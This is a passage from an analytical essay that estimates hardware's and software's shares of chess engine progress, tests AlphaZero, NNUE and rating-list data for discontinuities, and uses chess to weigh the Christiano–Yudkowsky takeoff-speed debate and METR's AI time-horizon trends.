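Grace estimated that hardware was responsible for about half of the progress in chess, and called the evidence "very noisy". According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), she took published estimates of how much doubling the hardware raises ratings, calculated how much Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) should have added, and credited software with the rest. Any error in the hardware estimate therefore also affects the software share.

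Levy and Newborn had tried to support their figure of 200 points per level by showing that the best programs gained that much for each level that faster hardware added between 1978 and 1989. Grace objected that this would leave roughly no software progress in those eleven years. As evidence that software does improve, she cited CCRL's ratings on equal hardware. The best engine of 2013 was rated 256 points above Rybka 1.1, the best of 2006, which is a gain of about 37 points a year from software alone.

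Much of the disagreement about hardware's share of progress comes from different estimates of the overall pace. At the Deep Blue team's rate of 200 points per tenfold increase in computing power, growth of 38% a year adds 28 points a year. That is 56% of Grace's 50 points a year, close to her estimate of half, but 74% of the 37.6 points that Thompson and colleagues found.

### Modern engines on old computers

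Running a new program at an old computer's speed separates the two more directly. The forum user hippke did this in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), using Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016. "Hardware overhang" means that computers are already powerful enough for a task but nobody has yet written good enough software. The experiment used 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, slowed-down copies of itself and several older engines. It limited the number of positions Stockfish could examine, then matched each limit to the computers of a particular year.

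Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level of 2850 when run at about the speed of a 100 MHz 486 processor from 1994. With software that good, a desktop computer could have matched the world champion three years before IBM's supercomputer did. The neural-network engine Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach 3000.

In July 2021 hippke published *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a more detailed version. It starts from Stockfish 8's CCRL rating of 3302, at 17.5 million positions a move, and repeatedly halves the number of positions. At each step the copy with more positions played the copy with fewer, over 100 games at first and 1,000 later. The table groups the twelve halvings into sets of four.

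| Positions per move | Rating | Average loss per halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million down to 1.1 million | 3302 to 3205 | 24 |
| 1.1 million down to 68,000 | 3205 to 2802 | 101 |
| 68,000 down to 4,300 | 2802 to 1903 | 225 |

Doubling the speed therefore adds nearly ten times as many rating points at the bottom of this range as at the top. The usual figure of 60 or 70 points per doubling holds only somewhere in between. Matches between copies of the same engine also tend to exaggerate rating gaps, so the rating losses may be somewhat too large across the whole range.

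Thompson and colleagues found that a straight line fits the ratings of six decades of programs quite well, even though each engine's own curve flattens. A plausible explanation is that developers kept redesigning their programs for faster computers, so each new engine's curve began to flatten later than the previous one's.

In the 2021 version, Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1997, about nine years before ordinary home programs did. Neither this date nor the earlier one, 1994, is very firm. In the table, a rating of 2850 takes roughly 80,000 positions a move. At the tournament pace of three minutes a move, that is fewer than 500 positions a second, and hippke lists a 386 from 1989 at 1,000 positions a second. But old computers had much less memory than the experiment allowed, and Stockfish 8 has to be recompiled before it will run on them.

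### Old engines on modern computers

The opposite experiment gives an old program a fast computer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked for both experiments in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) and offered prizes of $1,000 to $10,000. He wanted to separate the effects of bigger computers, better software, and software improvements that come only from designing for bigger computers. He proposed measuring how many times less computing power a new engine needs to match an old one on the old machine, and how many times more an old engine needs to match a new one on the new machine. If developers have mostly been adapting to faster computers, the second number will be much larger than the first.

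hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times its usual computing power to match Stockfish 13, while Stockfish 13 matched Stockfish 3 with about 27 times less than usual. These factors are close, so adaptation seems to have mattered little over those eight years, though the second figure rests on only ten games, and all the games were very fast.

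A good home processor became about eight times as fast over the same period. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the computing power closed 189 points of the gap. That is half of the 379 points separating the two versions on CCRL's list, but only 30% of the 631 points between them in Stockfish's own tests, where versions play one another.

For a longer comparison, Christiano wanted to use Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship, but hippke couldn't connect such an old version to modern testing software. Rebel 6, another strong program of the 1990s, replaced it. Stockfish won all 1,000 games in the first attempt, so there was no finite rating gap to calculate. A longer run on a rented server produced 18 draws in 1,911 games and no wins for Rebel, which gives a gap of 941 ± 63 points. Rebel had been rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. Subtracting the gap from Stockfish 13's rating of 3630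 puts Rebel at 2689 on the modern computer, 274 points higher. Hardware would then account for 23% of the 1,215 points between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on the modern computer.

That figure is imprecise because the two engines' ratings come from different lists. Rebel's comes from an SSDF list of December 1996, before the Swedish testers cut every rating by 100 points, and Stockfish's comes from CCRL. Lowering Rebel's rating by 100 points raises hardware's share to 28%. Using a rating of 3544 for Stockfish 13, which hippke took from another list, lowers the share to 17%.

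The gain from hardware also looked small to hippke, who put the increase in computing power at about 200-fold. But at the time limits and speed reported for the test, the program would have searched only about three million positions per move, not 17.5 million, which makes the increase closer to 35-fold. At that ratio, the 274-point gain is about 53 points per doubling of computing power, which is not unusual.

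| Estimate | Period | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|
| Grace, subtracting hardware from the overall trend | four decades to 2013 | about 50% |
| Deep Blue team's rule, with Thompson and colleagues' growth rates | 1957–2019 | about 74% |
| hippke, Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13 | 2013–2021 | 30–50% |
| hippke, Rebel 6 to Stockfish 13 | about 25 years to 2021 | 17–28% |

Both of hippke's comparisons end with Stockfish 13, which uses the neural-network evaluation that Stockfish adopted in 2020, so they may show a larger contribution from software than comparisons covering only earlier decades would.

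Regan mentions an informal test from 2014 that also favours software. A then-current engine on a smartphone soundly beat an engine from ten years earlier running on hardware fifty times as fast. By the Deep Blue team's rule, a fifty-fold speed advantage is worth 340 points. If that rule held for the older engine, software gained more than 340 points in a decade.

### One event on three metrics

Deep Blue's 1997 match shows how much the choice of metric matters. The table compares the 1997 machine first with the trends from Thompson and colleagues, then with the version of Deep Blue that lost in 1996. The last column gives the discontinuities after subtracting the 1.2 years between the matches.

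| Metric | Against the 1957–2019 trend | Against the 1996 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | about 9 years ahead | 4.5 years |
| Positions per second | about 16 years ahead | 0.9 years |
| Elo at fixed hardware | 209 points below the line | 4.4 or 37 years |

The trend in computing power reaches about 1.1 million positions a second in 1997. Deep Blue was about 180 times as fast, a speed the trend doesn't reach until 2013. Most of this lead already existed in 1996, when the earlier machine ran at about half the speed and was some 15 years ahead of the trend. Doubling the speed is equal to 2.2 years of growth at the trend's rate of 38% a year.

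The trend rating for 1997 is about 2540. Deep Blue was 338 points above that, or nine years of progress at 37.6 points a year. These comparisons use a line fitted to data from before and after the match, so they don't measure a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, but they show that Deep Blue was further ahead in speed than in playing strength.

The last row removes the effect of hardware. On the fitted slope, the doubled speed accounts for about 73 of the 213 points gained between the matches, leaving 140. If software normally contributed 25 points a year, half of Grace's 50, this is a discontinuity of 4.4 years.

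The trends reported by Thompson and colleagues imply a much lower software rate. Computing power growing at 38% a year accounts for 33.9 of the 37.6 rating points gained a year, leaving 3.7 for everything else. At that rate, a 140-point jump is a discontinuity of about 37 years, well past AI Impacts' threshold of ten.

The 37-year result is not good evidence of a breakthrough, because it divides a very uncertain gain by a tiny and equally uncertain rate. The software gain of 213 points has a margin of error of about 305, so it could easily be zero. But if hardware drove nearly all progress in chess, even a modest improvement in software represents decades of normal software progress.

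### Capability, spending and ideas

Elo is the right metric for total capability, which is how well the best system plays, regardless of how its builders achieved that. People who worry that one AI system will suddenly pull ahead of the others would generally want this metric, since a system that leads because its owner spent a hundred times as much still leads. AI Impacts used Elo, but only for home computers.

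Positions per second is closer to a measure of spending, but an imperfect one, because hardware gets cheaper every year and the number also depends on the program. An engine that evaluates each position more carefully examines fewer of them on the same computer, and Thompson and colleagues name DeepMind's AlphaZero as an extreme case. Their chart of system costs tracks spending more directly. It shows the cost of the computers used for chess rising until the Deep Blue matches and then falling, so a researcher interested in spending would treat 1997 as a peak.

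To separate the effect of new ideas from that of faster hardware, researchers compare programs on fixed hardware or estimate how much less computing power a new program needs to play at the same level. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses the second method for Stockfish. It converts a gain of D rating points into an efficiency factor of exp(D/143), so 100 points count as a doubling of software efficiency.

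The increase in computing power equivalent to a given rating gain depends heavily on how many points each doubling adds. A gain of 100 points is equivalent to 2.6 times the computing power with the slope from Thompson and colleagues, and 3.2 times with the Deep Blue team's rule. At the highest speeds in hippke's Stockfish 8 experiment, where each doubling adds few points, it is equivalent to about 16 times. A 100-point gain by a modern engine could therefore represent a routine year of new ideas or an exceptional one, depending on which conversion is used.

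Comparing engines on the same hardware doesn't completely separate the effect of ideas from that of computing power. Stockfish's developers test changes on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers, and *Estimating Idea Production* measures research effort by the number of tests per day. Faster computers let developers run more tests and find more improvements, which then count as software progress. Christiano wanted to exclude opening books and endgame tables that had taken more computing power to produce than the old engine's developers could have obtained. Applying that rule to everything developers have learned from large-scale testing would be much harder, because the results are spread throughout the program.

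## Neural-network engines since 2017

Thompson and colleagues fitted a line relating rating to positions examined per second across six decades of chess programs. It predicts a rating of about 2265 for an engine that examines 80,000 positions a second. In December 2017, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which ran at that speed and beat one of the strongest programs in the world. AlphaZero's rating would be more than 1,200 points above the line, though its Elo lead over the program it beat was much smaller.

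### AlphaZero

Stockfish and Deep Blue scored positions with formulas that people had designed and tuned. AlphaZero used a deep neural network that estimated how promising each move in a position was and how the game would probably end. Its search followed the moves the network rated highest, with some preference for moves it had not tried much.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero, which started from random play with only the rules of chess. It played 44 million games against itself, and training adjusted its neural network to predict the results and the moves that its search had preferred. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish 8 after four hours of the nine-hour training run, which used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to produce the games and 64 newer ones to train the network.

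In a match of 100 games at a minute a move, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Its score of 64% converts to a rating gap of 100 points, with a 95% range of about 68 to 134. AlphaZero also played 100 games from each of twelve popular openings. It won 290 of those 1,200 games, drew 886 and lost 24, which converts to a gap of 78 points.

DeepMind's chart of the training run puts the finished program just below 3500. The team calculated that figure from games at one second a move and set Stockfish's own rating from a published value, so it doesn't belong to SSDF's pool. If it did, and AlphaZero had led the Swedish list at the end of 2017 with 3500, the gain over the 2016 record would have been 134 points:

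discontinuity = (3500 − 3366) / 54.2 − 1 = 1.5 years

The 100-point gap to Stockfish 8 is a discontinuity of 0.8 years, after subtracting the roughly one year since that engine's release. Even at the slower rate of 30 points a year for software alone, the discontinuity is only 2.3 years. SSDF's leader reached 3502 by the end of 2018 without a neural network.

AlphaZero and Stockfish also ran on different hardware, so nobody can say exactly how much of the 100 points came from the program itself. AlphaZero used four of Google's chips, while Stockfish had 64 processor threads and one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined.

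### One system for several games

The stronger case for a jump is AlphaZero's generality. DeepMind used the same algorithm, network design and settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), apart from one adjustment for the number of legal moves. In shogi, AlphaZero beat the champion program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with two draws. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first demonstration that a program can be both general and strong.

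DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, however, so the chess network couldn't play shogi. The general part was the training method.

AI Impacts recorded the claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in playing several games with one system, but did not investigate it. The group questioned whether anyone had cared enough about that metric to work on it. It also argued that one jump among many areas of AI would be weak evidence of where to expect another. It would have raised its estimate of future jumps if recent AI progress had included at least one substantial discontinuity on a metric that people had already put some effort into.

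Counting the games each program mastered gives only two data points, both from the same year, which is too few for AI Impacts' test. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's previous program, had mastered one game, and AlphaZero mastered three by the same method.

A better candidate is the strength of chess programs that learned to evaluate positions. Researchers had worked on such programs since at least the 1990s, and Silver and colleagues summarise the results. NeuroChess won 13% of its games against a standard program in 1995. KnightCap reached master level by 2000, Giraffe played like an international master in 2015, and DeepChess reached a strong grandmaster level in 2016.

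Suppose that KnightCap's level corresponds to a rating of 2200 and DeepChess's to 2600. Progress then averaged 25 points a year, and AlphaZero at 3500 was 900 points ahead of DeepChess:

discontinuity = 900 / 25 − 1 = 35 years

If DeepChess's true rating was 2800, the jump still equals about 18 years of progress. Either figure exceeds the ten-year threshold, on a metric with two decades of prior work. But the ratings are guesses based on human titles, and the trend has only a few points. DeepMind also used thousands of specialised chips to produce its training games, so some of the jump probably came from higher spending. The metric is also narrow, because it covers only engines that learned their evaluation, which doesn't matter to someone who just wants the best chess engine.

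### Stockfish and NNUE

When AlphaZero appeared, no engine with a conventional search had benefited from using a neural network. The networks judged positions well, but so slowly that engines using faster, handwritten formulas played better. Programmers of shogi engines solved this problem with NNUE, an "efficiently updatable" neural network. Each move changes only a few pieces, so the engine can reuse most of the calculation from the previous position, and the network runs quickly on an ordinary processor.

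Stockfish's developers adopted NNUE in August 2020 and released it in Stockfish 12 that September. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, describes engines of this type as the state of the art, able to beat Leela Chess Zero and run on a standard home computer.

Stockfish 12 reportedly won ten times as many game pairs as it lost against Stockfish 11. A game pair is two games from the same opening, with each engine playing White once. The Elo gain can't be calculated from this ratio alone, because it also depends on how many pairs were tied. If pairs are usually won by 1½ to ½, the gain is 151 Elo points with no ties, 102 with 30% of pairs tied and 72 with half of them tied.

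SSDF's tests of another engine support a figure near the middle. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* puts Dragon Komodo 2.51, which uses NNUE, more than 100 points above the best earlier Komodo without it. Both comparisons also reflect any other improvements the developers made between versions.

*Estimating Idea Production*, by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, counts 100 rating points as a doubling of efficiency, based on the Stockfish project's measurements of how much extra speed raises ratings. The study estimates that efficiency grew 55% a year between 2013 and 2024, which converts to about 63 points a year (143 × ln(1.55)). Removing 100 points for the 2020 step leaves an average of about 54 a year over the eleven years, which happens to match the average for SSDF's leaders from 1984 to 2019.

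The next table converts three possible sizes of the step into years. It subtracts no elapsed time because the developers added the network all at once.

| Gain from NNUE | Efficiency factor | Years at 54 points a year (Stockfish and SSDF) | Years at 30 points a year (SSDF, software only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 points | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 100 points | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 150 points | 2.9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |

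At 54 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would have required a gain of 540 points, or a program about 44 times as efficient. Stockfish had also improved this quickly before, gaining 120 points in the twelve months after its developers set up Fishtest in 2013.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho nevertheless call the 2020 step a notable discontinuity. They compare it with Stockfish's ordinary fluctuations, which are small because their data has about 255 ratings in eleven years. They model progress as a random process that can include sudden jumps. When they leave 2020 out of the data, the fitted process has almost no jumps. Even with 2020 included, their simulations seldom produce a step of that kind. A doubling within weeks can therefore be very unusual even if it amounts to only two years of progress.

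The number of years also depends on the scale used to measure progress. At 54 points a year, Stockfish would have become about 14 times as efficient between 2013 and 2020. A straight line through those efficiency factors rises by 1.9 units a year, so going from 14 to 28 counts as 7.5 years of progress and a 150-point gain counts as 14 years. Because the curve bends upwards so clearly, AI Impacts would probably have fitted an exponential to it, which gives the figures in the table.

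### The Swedish list after 2018

AI Impacts' chess series ends in 2018, before NNUE. SSDF published ratings for five more years, and the table extends the earlier calculation through those years, with the prior rate again measured from 1984.

| Year | Leading engine | Rating | Prior rate (points a year) | Discontinuity (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Stockfish 10 | 3529 | 55.0 | −0.5 |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 NNUE | 3573 | 54.2 | −0.2 |
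| 2021 | Stockfish 13 | 3578 | 53.9 | −0.9 |
| 2022 | Leela Chess Zero | 3581 | 52.6 | −0.9 |
| 2023 | Leela Chess Zero | 3586 | 51.3 | −0.9 |

Every record came later than the trend predicted. The top rating rose 44 points in 2020, the year of NNUE, compared with 96 in 2018 on the same test computer. It then rose only 13 points in three years. From 2018 to 2023 the average gain was 17 points a year, less than a third of the earlier pace.

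Each of the last three gains is too small to be meaningful on its own. Sandin, in *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31*, gives Leela 3586 with a margin of about 30 points either way after 600 games, and Stockfish 16 3582 with a margin of about 50 after 200. Stockfish 15 and Dragon Komodo 3 are also within 17 points of the lead. The 2022 rating is also uncertain because *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* lists Stockfish 15 at 3574, one point behind Leela, which would put the leader at 3575 instead of 3581. In that case 2022 set no record, but the test result is the same.

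When ratings are nearly flat, as in this stretch, even a small gain counts as many years of progress. If the trend starts in 2020, the prior rate is 4.3 points a year, and a gain of only 48 points in 2024 would have been a ten-year discontinuity.

No such gain could appear, because the list had ended. In July 2026, the Our World in Data chart still stopped at 2023. CCRL is the nearest substitute. Banks reported in *Progress over the last 18 years* (December 2024) that Stockfish 17 was 950 points above Spike 1.1, a 2006 engine rated 2690, on the single-processor list. That puts Stockfish at about 3640, and CCRL's 2026 estimate is around 3650. The two figures may come from different lists, but a rise of about 10 points in nearly two years does not suggest a jump.

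Banks's comparison averages 53 points a year over 18 years, although Spike had won an amateur championship and was some way behind the best engine of its time. Another forum member pointed out that CEGT measured the improvement at over 1,100 points, and attributed such differences to the choice of rating list and rating program.

### Draws and openings at the top

AlphaZero's 100-point gap was the largest that its match allowed. If two engines draw a share d of their games and the stronger one wins all the rest, it scores 1 − d/2, and the rating formula gives:

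largest gap = 400 × log₁₀((2 − d) / d)

| Share of games drawn | Highest possible score | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 points |
| 72% (AlphaZero against Stockfish) | 64% | 100 points |
| 84% | 58% | 56 points |
| 95% | 52.5% | 17 points |

Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in chess compared with shogi or Go. AlphaZero lost eight games to the shogi champion and none to Stockfish, yet its shogi score converts to a lead of about 400 Elo points, compared with about 100 in chess.

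An engine that met SSDF's ten-year threshold of about 550 points could draw at most 8% of its games against the previous leader. Engines near the top draw far more often, partly because chess is probably a draw with best play.

Testers can widen rating gaps by choosing unbalanced openings. Suppose one engine wins 10% of its games against a rival from balanced positions and draws the rest. It scores 55%, a gap of 35 points. Now suppose the same engines play pairs of games from positions that strongly favour White, swapping colours between games. If the better engine wins with White and draws with Black in half of the pairs, and the other pairs finish level, it scores 62.5%, a gap of 89 points, although neither engine has improved.

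Stefan Pohl runs a rating list that uses unbalanced openings taken from human games. In January 2026 he had Stockfish 17.1 fixed at 3854, about 200 points above CCRL's figures for the engine. He calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engine ratings stopped having a realistic human meaning once engines became superhuman. A jump on his list would need to be compared with a trend from the same list, because the openings enlarge ordinary gains as well as jumps.

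Even with selected openings, engines may not have room for much more progress. In Banks's thread, forum member Graham Laight extrapolated from charts of draw rates that a player becomes unbeatable at a rating of around 4200. If he is right, Stockfish can gain only about 560 more points on CCRL's scale, roughly what a single ten-year discontinuity would require.

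## Disputes over which trend to draw

Since at least 2018, people have used the smooth rise of computer chess ratings in arguments about AI in general. A month after DeepMind announced AlphaZero, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). It points out that Elo ratings had climbed in a nearly straight line for several decades, while computer speed and algorithms improved exponentially. It concludes that exponential improvement in the inputs to an AI system sometimes produces slower improvement in its performance.

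Some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. They have a point, since gaining 50 points a year multiplies an engine's odds against a fixed opponent by 1.33 every year. Whether performance lagged behind the inputs therefore depends on whether it is more natural to measure performance by rating or by odds. Others thought that AlphaZero, which was missing from the graph, overturned the argument. It doesn't, because it would have been about 1.5 years ahead of trend on SSDF's scale.

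Katja Grace's 2020 summary of the AI Impacts project describes progress in computer chess as so smooth that the 2008 rating, four years ahead of the trend, is "eye-catching". She also asks whether trends in AI behave like other trends. The project studied two AI cases, chess and AlexNet, and found no substantial discontinuity in either, though Grace notes that two isn't very many.

The project's results support her caution. Eighteen of its 38 trends had no substantial discontinuity, so someone who picked two at random would find none in either about 22% of the time (18/38 × 17/37). Two smooth AI trends would therefore be unsurprising even if discontinuities were as common in AI as in bridges, ships, explosives and the project's other subjects.

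Some people remember the project as finding jumps to be rarer than it did. One reader was surprised on rereading Grace's summary about two years later, having remembered its message as "discontinuities barely happen at all", with nuclear weapons as a questionable exception. The summary lists ten large, clear jumps. Grace wrote that the work had convinced her such jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not that common. On average, the jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend.

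### Christiano's case for gradual progress

Paul Christiano, whose questions about chess software prompted hippke's later experiments, is a leading advocate of the view that AI will improve gradually. Scott Alexander summarised his argument in the 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. According to this argument, when people can build something impressive, they could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier. That version would still be useful, so a transformative technology should rarely appear without weaker predecessors.

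Christiano's argument assumes that many teams work on any obviously valuable goal and quickly find the easy improvements. He expects large jumps mainly where few people have tried, as in computer Go before DeepMind. His testable forecast is that the world economy will double in size over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year, though he still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

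Paul Christiano often compares AI progress to chess engines, ships, computers and the Industrial Revolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects a much more abrupt change, prefers nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, Bitcoin and the evolution of humans from apes. Scott Alexander calls this exchange "reference class tennis" because each side can always answer with another analogy.

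The Swedish list favors Christiano's theory because dozens of developers competed for the top place and none got far ahead for long. The strongest challenge to the theory would come from a small, well-funded project outside the market, but the list omits the best example, Deep Blue. Smooth progress among home programs therefore confirms only the part of the theory that few people would dispute.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised a related problem: whether "few people" work in a field depends on where one draws its boundary. Few people were working on powered aeroplanes in 1903, but plenty were working on flight if balloons and airships count. After any jump, a defender of gradual progress can draw the boundary tightly around the new invention and call the field neglected. Another commenter replied that the theory predicts this, because progress is jumpier in narrow fields than in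 broad ones, where jumps average out. Chess fits that pattern. AlphaZero was perhaps 35 years ahead among engines that had learned to evaluate positions, a small field, but less than two years ahead among all engines. The reply doesn't give forecasters a way to choose the boundary before a jump, though.

### Metrics chosen afterwards

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about chess directly in a September 2021 online conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who also forecasts AI progress. In the transcript, Christiano asks what Yudkowsky expects a graph of chess engine quality to look like. Yudkowsky guesses that the slope rose a bit for Deep Blue, levelled off, and then jumped for DeepMind's programs. He adds that he has no strong opinion and doesn't remember anyone saying that the chess trend had broken upwards.

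Christiano then posted the SSDF list. He thought its last data point was the first version with a neural network, and he wanted one more before judging the network's effect. SSDF's ratings up to 2023 include three more, with gains of 5, 3 and 5 rating points. Yudkowsky's guess did badly on this list, but the list never included Deep Blue or AlphaZero, and the high share of draws limited any late gain.

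The main disagreement was over Go. Christiano estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. A stone is a unit of handicap, because a weaker player may start with extra stones on the board. He first estimated that AlphaZero was about six years ahead of that trend, or five years ahead of the nearest competition.

Yudkowsky disputed that Elo was the obvious metric. He worried that somebody had "fiddle[d] their hindsight" until the past looked predictable, and asked what the chess graph would look like in pawn handicaps. He accepts only one smooth series, world output, as a natural choice, and thinks it is smooth because it adds up many smaller things. He also suggested that some graph, such as destruction per dollar of total military spending, could make even the atomic bomb look like a continuation of past trends. AI Impacts' own cost figures for the bomb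 come close to that.

A commenter on Alexander's post made the general objection that people can always find some metric, group or period afterwards that roughly fits a straight line. The commenter gave the example of Go programs, whose Elo ratings would probably have risen continuously if measured only inside DeepMind's London office from 2014 to 2018, however abrupt the result looked to everyone else.

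People can just as easily find a jump afterwards. Suppose someone measures chess progress by an engine's odds of beating the 1984 leader, and fits a straight line to those odds. By the standard formula, the 2007 leader was favoured by about 1,820 to 1 and the 2008 leader by about 10,400 to 1:

prior rate = (1,820 − 1) / 23 = 79 a year

discontinuity = (10,411 − 1,820) / 79 − 1 = about 108 years

Rybka 3's release is now a large discontinuity, although the ratings haven't changed. Because the odds curve upwards, AI Impacts would fit an exponential, which would bring the figure back to 4.3 years. Its preference for the simplest curve that fits gives some protection against tricks like this one, but not against a poor choice of group or period.

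As Alexander explains it, Yudkowsky's deeper point is that people may have a smooth metric and still not know beforehand where on it the important changes will come. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, although the AI's IQ tripled in both years.

Chess is unusual in that everyone knew what rating engines needed to overtake the best human players, because the human champion also had a rating.

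### Choosing the metric beforehand

Christiano replied to the charge of hindsight that the Go graph he had posted was from 2014, before AlphaGo. He also explained that "stones" was just his name for a fixed Elo difference of about 230 points, so he was already using Yudkowsky's preferred metric. Yudkowsky accepted this.

Switching to Elo made the jump larger. Christiano put AlphaZero about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012 (his figures come from DeepMind's paper on its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero), and the earlier pace at about 200 points a year:

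discontinuity = 3,200 / 200 − 5 = 11 years

He subtracted at least two years for better hardware and some more because self-play exaggerates rating gaps, which left seven to nine years. He later said his best guess, all things considered, was ten, twice what he had estimated earlier in the exchange. If the pace was one full stone a year, or 230 points, the calculation gives 8.9 years before any deductions. Whether Go passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold therefore depends on whether a stone took twelve months or fourteen.

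A metric chosen in advance can thus still show a jump, and a forecast based on it can fail. Nick Bostrom wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that Go programs were improving by about one amateur grade a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016. DeepMind's effort partly explains the jump. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, DeepMind used a large team by the standards of computer Go and a great deal of computing power. That supports Christiano's account of the jump, but it wouldn't have helped anyone extrapolating the old trend in 2014.

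Chess passes this test more easily because people were using Elo to forecast computer chess well before 1997. The Deep Thought team did so in 1990 and Coles in 1994. The Deep Thought team's forecast, based on search depth, was about 520 points too high for the machine that beat Kasparov.

Extrapolating ratings over time would have worked better. Starting from Deep Thought's 2552 in 1988, a pace of 40 to 50 points a year reaches Kasparov's 1997 rating of 2820 between 1994 and 1995. If the American scale inflated Deep Thought's rating by 100 points, the range is 1996 to early 1998. A forecaster in 1988 could not have known Kasparov's 1997 rating, but would have got roughly the right decade from this line and, with the correction, nearly the right year.

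The Swedish SSDF ratings allow a stricter test. The next table takes their trend from 1984 to the end of 1996, the last year-end before Deep Blue's victory, and extends it at 58.8 points a year without later adjustment.

| Year-end | Forecast from 1996 | Actual leader | Ahead of forecast (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2690 | 2759 | 1.2 |
| 2007 | 2984 | 2935 | −0.8 |
| 2008 | 3043 | 3238 | 3.3 |
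| 2013 | 3337 | 3241 | −1.6 |
| 2018 | 3631 | 3502 | −2.2 |
| 2023 | 3925 | 3586 | −5.8 |

For two decades, the forecast was never off by much more than three years at these dates. It also predicts that the top entry on SSDF's list would pass Kasparov's peak rating of 2851 in late 2005, which happened in 2006. SSDF cut its ratings by about 100 points in 2000, so a forecaster in 1996 would have seen higher ratings and expected the crossing around the start of 2004. After 2018, progress was slower than the line predicts.

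SSDF's testers settled on their rating scale in the 1980s to rank programs for hobbyists, and they had no stake in debates about AI takeoff. This is decent evidence that the smoothness of the SSDF list isn't a result of choosing the metric afterwards. But AI Impacts chose this list over others in hindsight, and that choice left out Deep Blue.

The writer Gwern, a sharp critic of extrapolated trends in AI, grants that games are a special case. Matthew Barnett had pointed out that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, was only a year or two ahead of trend on the Penn Treebank, a standard test of how well a model predicts text. Gwern replied that nobody could have used that score to predict when a model would begin to write working programs or learn a task from a few examples, and asked whether anyone had written down such predictions beforehand. But in Go, he wrote, Elo "is in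 fact the ultimate objective, and not a proxy", which is also true of chess.

Gwern also objects that a trend line explains nothing by itself. In his view, progress comes from a series of methods that each improve quickly and then stall, and the line continues only if someone finds the next method. Go programs based on the older search technique had stalled before AlphaGo, so drawing a line through them and AlphaGo hides the discovery that kept the line going. The leaders in SSDF's record similarly gained almost nothing for five years after 2008.

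Christiano asks critics of this kind to name any measurable quantity they prefer to his benchmarks and revenue figures, and says he will predict that it changes gradually. Barnett made a similar request and found it a little suspicious that the smooth quantities are so easy to measure while the jumpy ones are so hard. The critics understandably struggle to name a quantity, since they claim that nobody knows which one will matter, but this difficulty also makes their position hard to test.

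Even agreement about chess would not settle the main dispute. Yudkowsky told Christiano that he expects AI to be unlike earlier technologies, and that he would worry about it far less if it were just like coal or nuclear weapons.

### The same choice in current AI

In current AI, the choice of period matters as much as the choice of metric. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reports that this horizon doubled about every 197 days on the trend since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

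A model with twice the horizon that the trend predicts is one doubling time ahead of schedule, which is 197, 131 or 89 days depending on the trend. The same extra doubling therefore looks more than twice as large on the slowest trend as on the fastest.

The choice of trend can determine whether a model counts as early or late. In METR's table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released 273 days later, has a horizon of 320 minutes, an increase of 2.4 doublings. The third column below is the number of doublings times the doubling time, minus the 273 elapsed days. The last column is how far above trend a model would have to be for a ten-year discontinuity.

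| Trend since | One extra doubling | Opus 4.5 compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Multiple of trend for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 203 days early | about 380,000 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 43 days early | about 250 million |
| 2024 | 89 days | 58 days late | about 2 trillion |

These trends include Opus 4.5 itself, but AI Impacts' method would use only earlier models. A trend drawn from GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in February 2025 has a doubling time of about 174 days. Opus 4.5 arrived 147 days ahead of that trend, which AI Impacts would count as 0.4 years, the same as HIARCS 6.0 in 1997.

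Later corrections are of similar size. In March 2026 METR reported that a change to its modelling had cut its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut equals 63 days of progress on the slowest trend and 29 on the fastest. If the full cut applied to Opus 4.5 and none of it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4.5 would be almost exactly on the 131-day trend.

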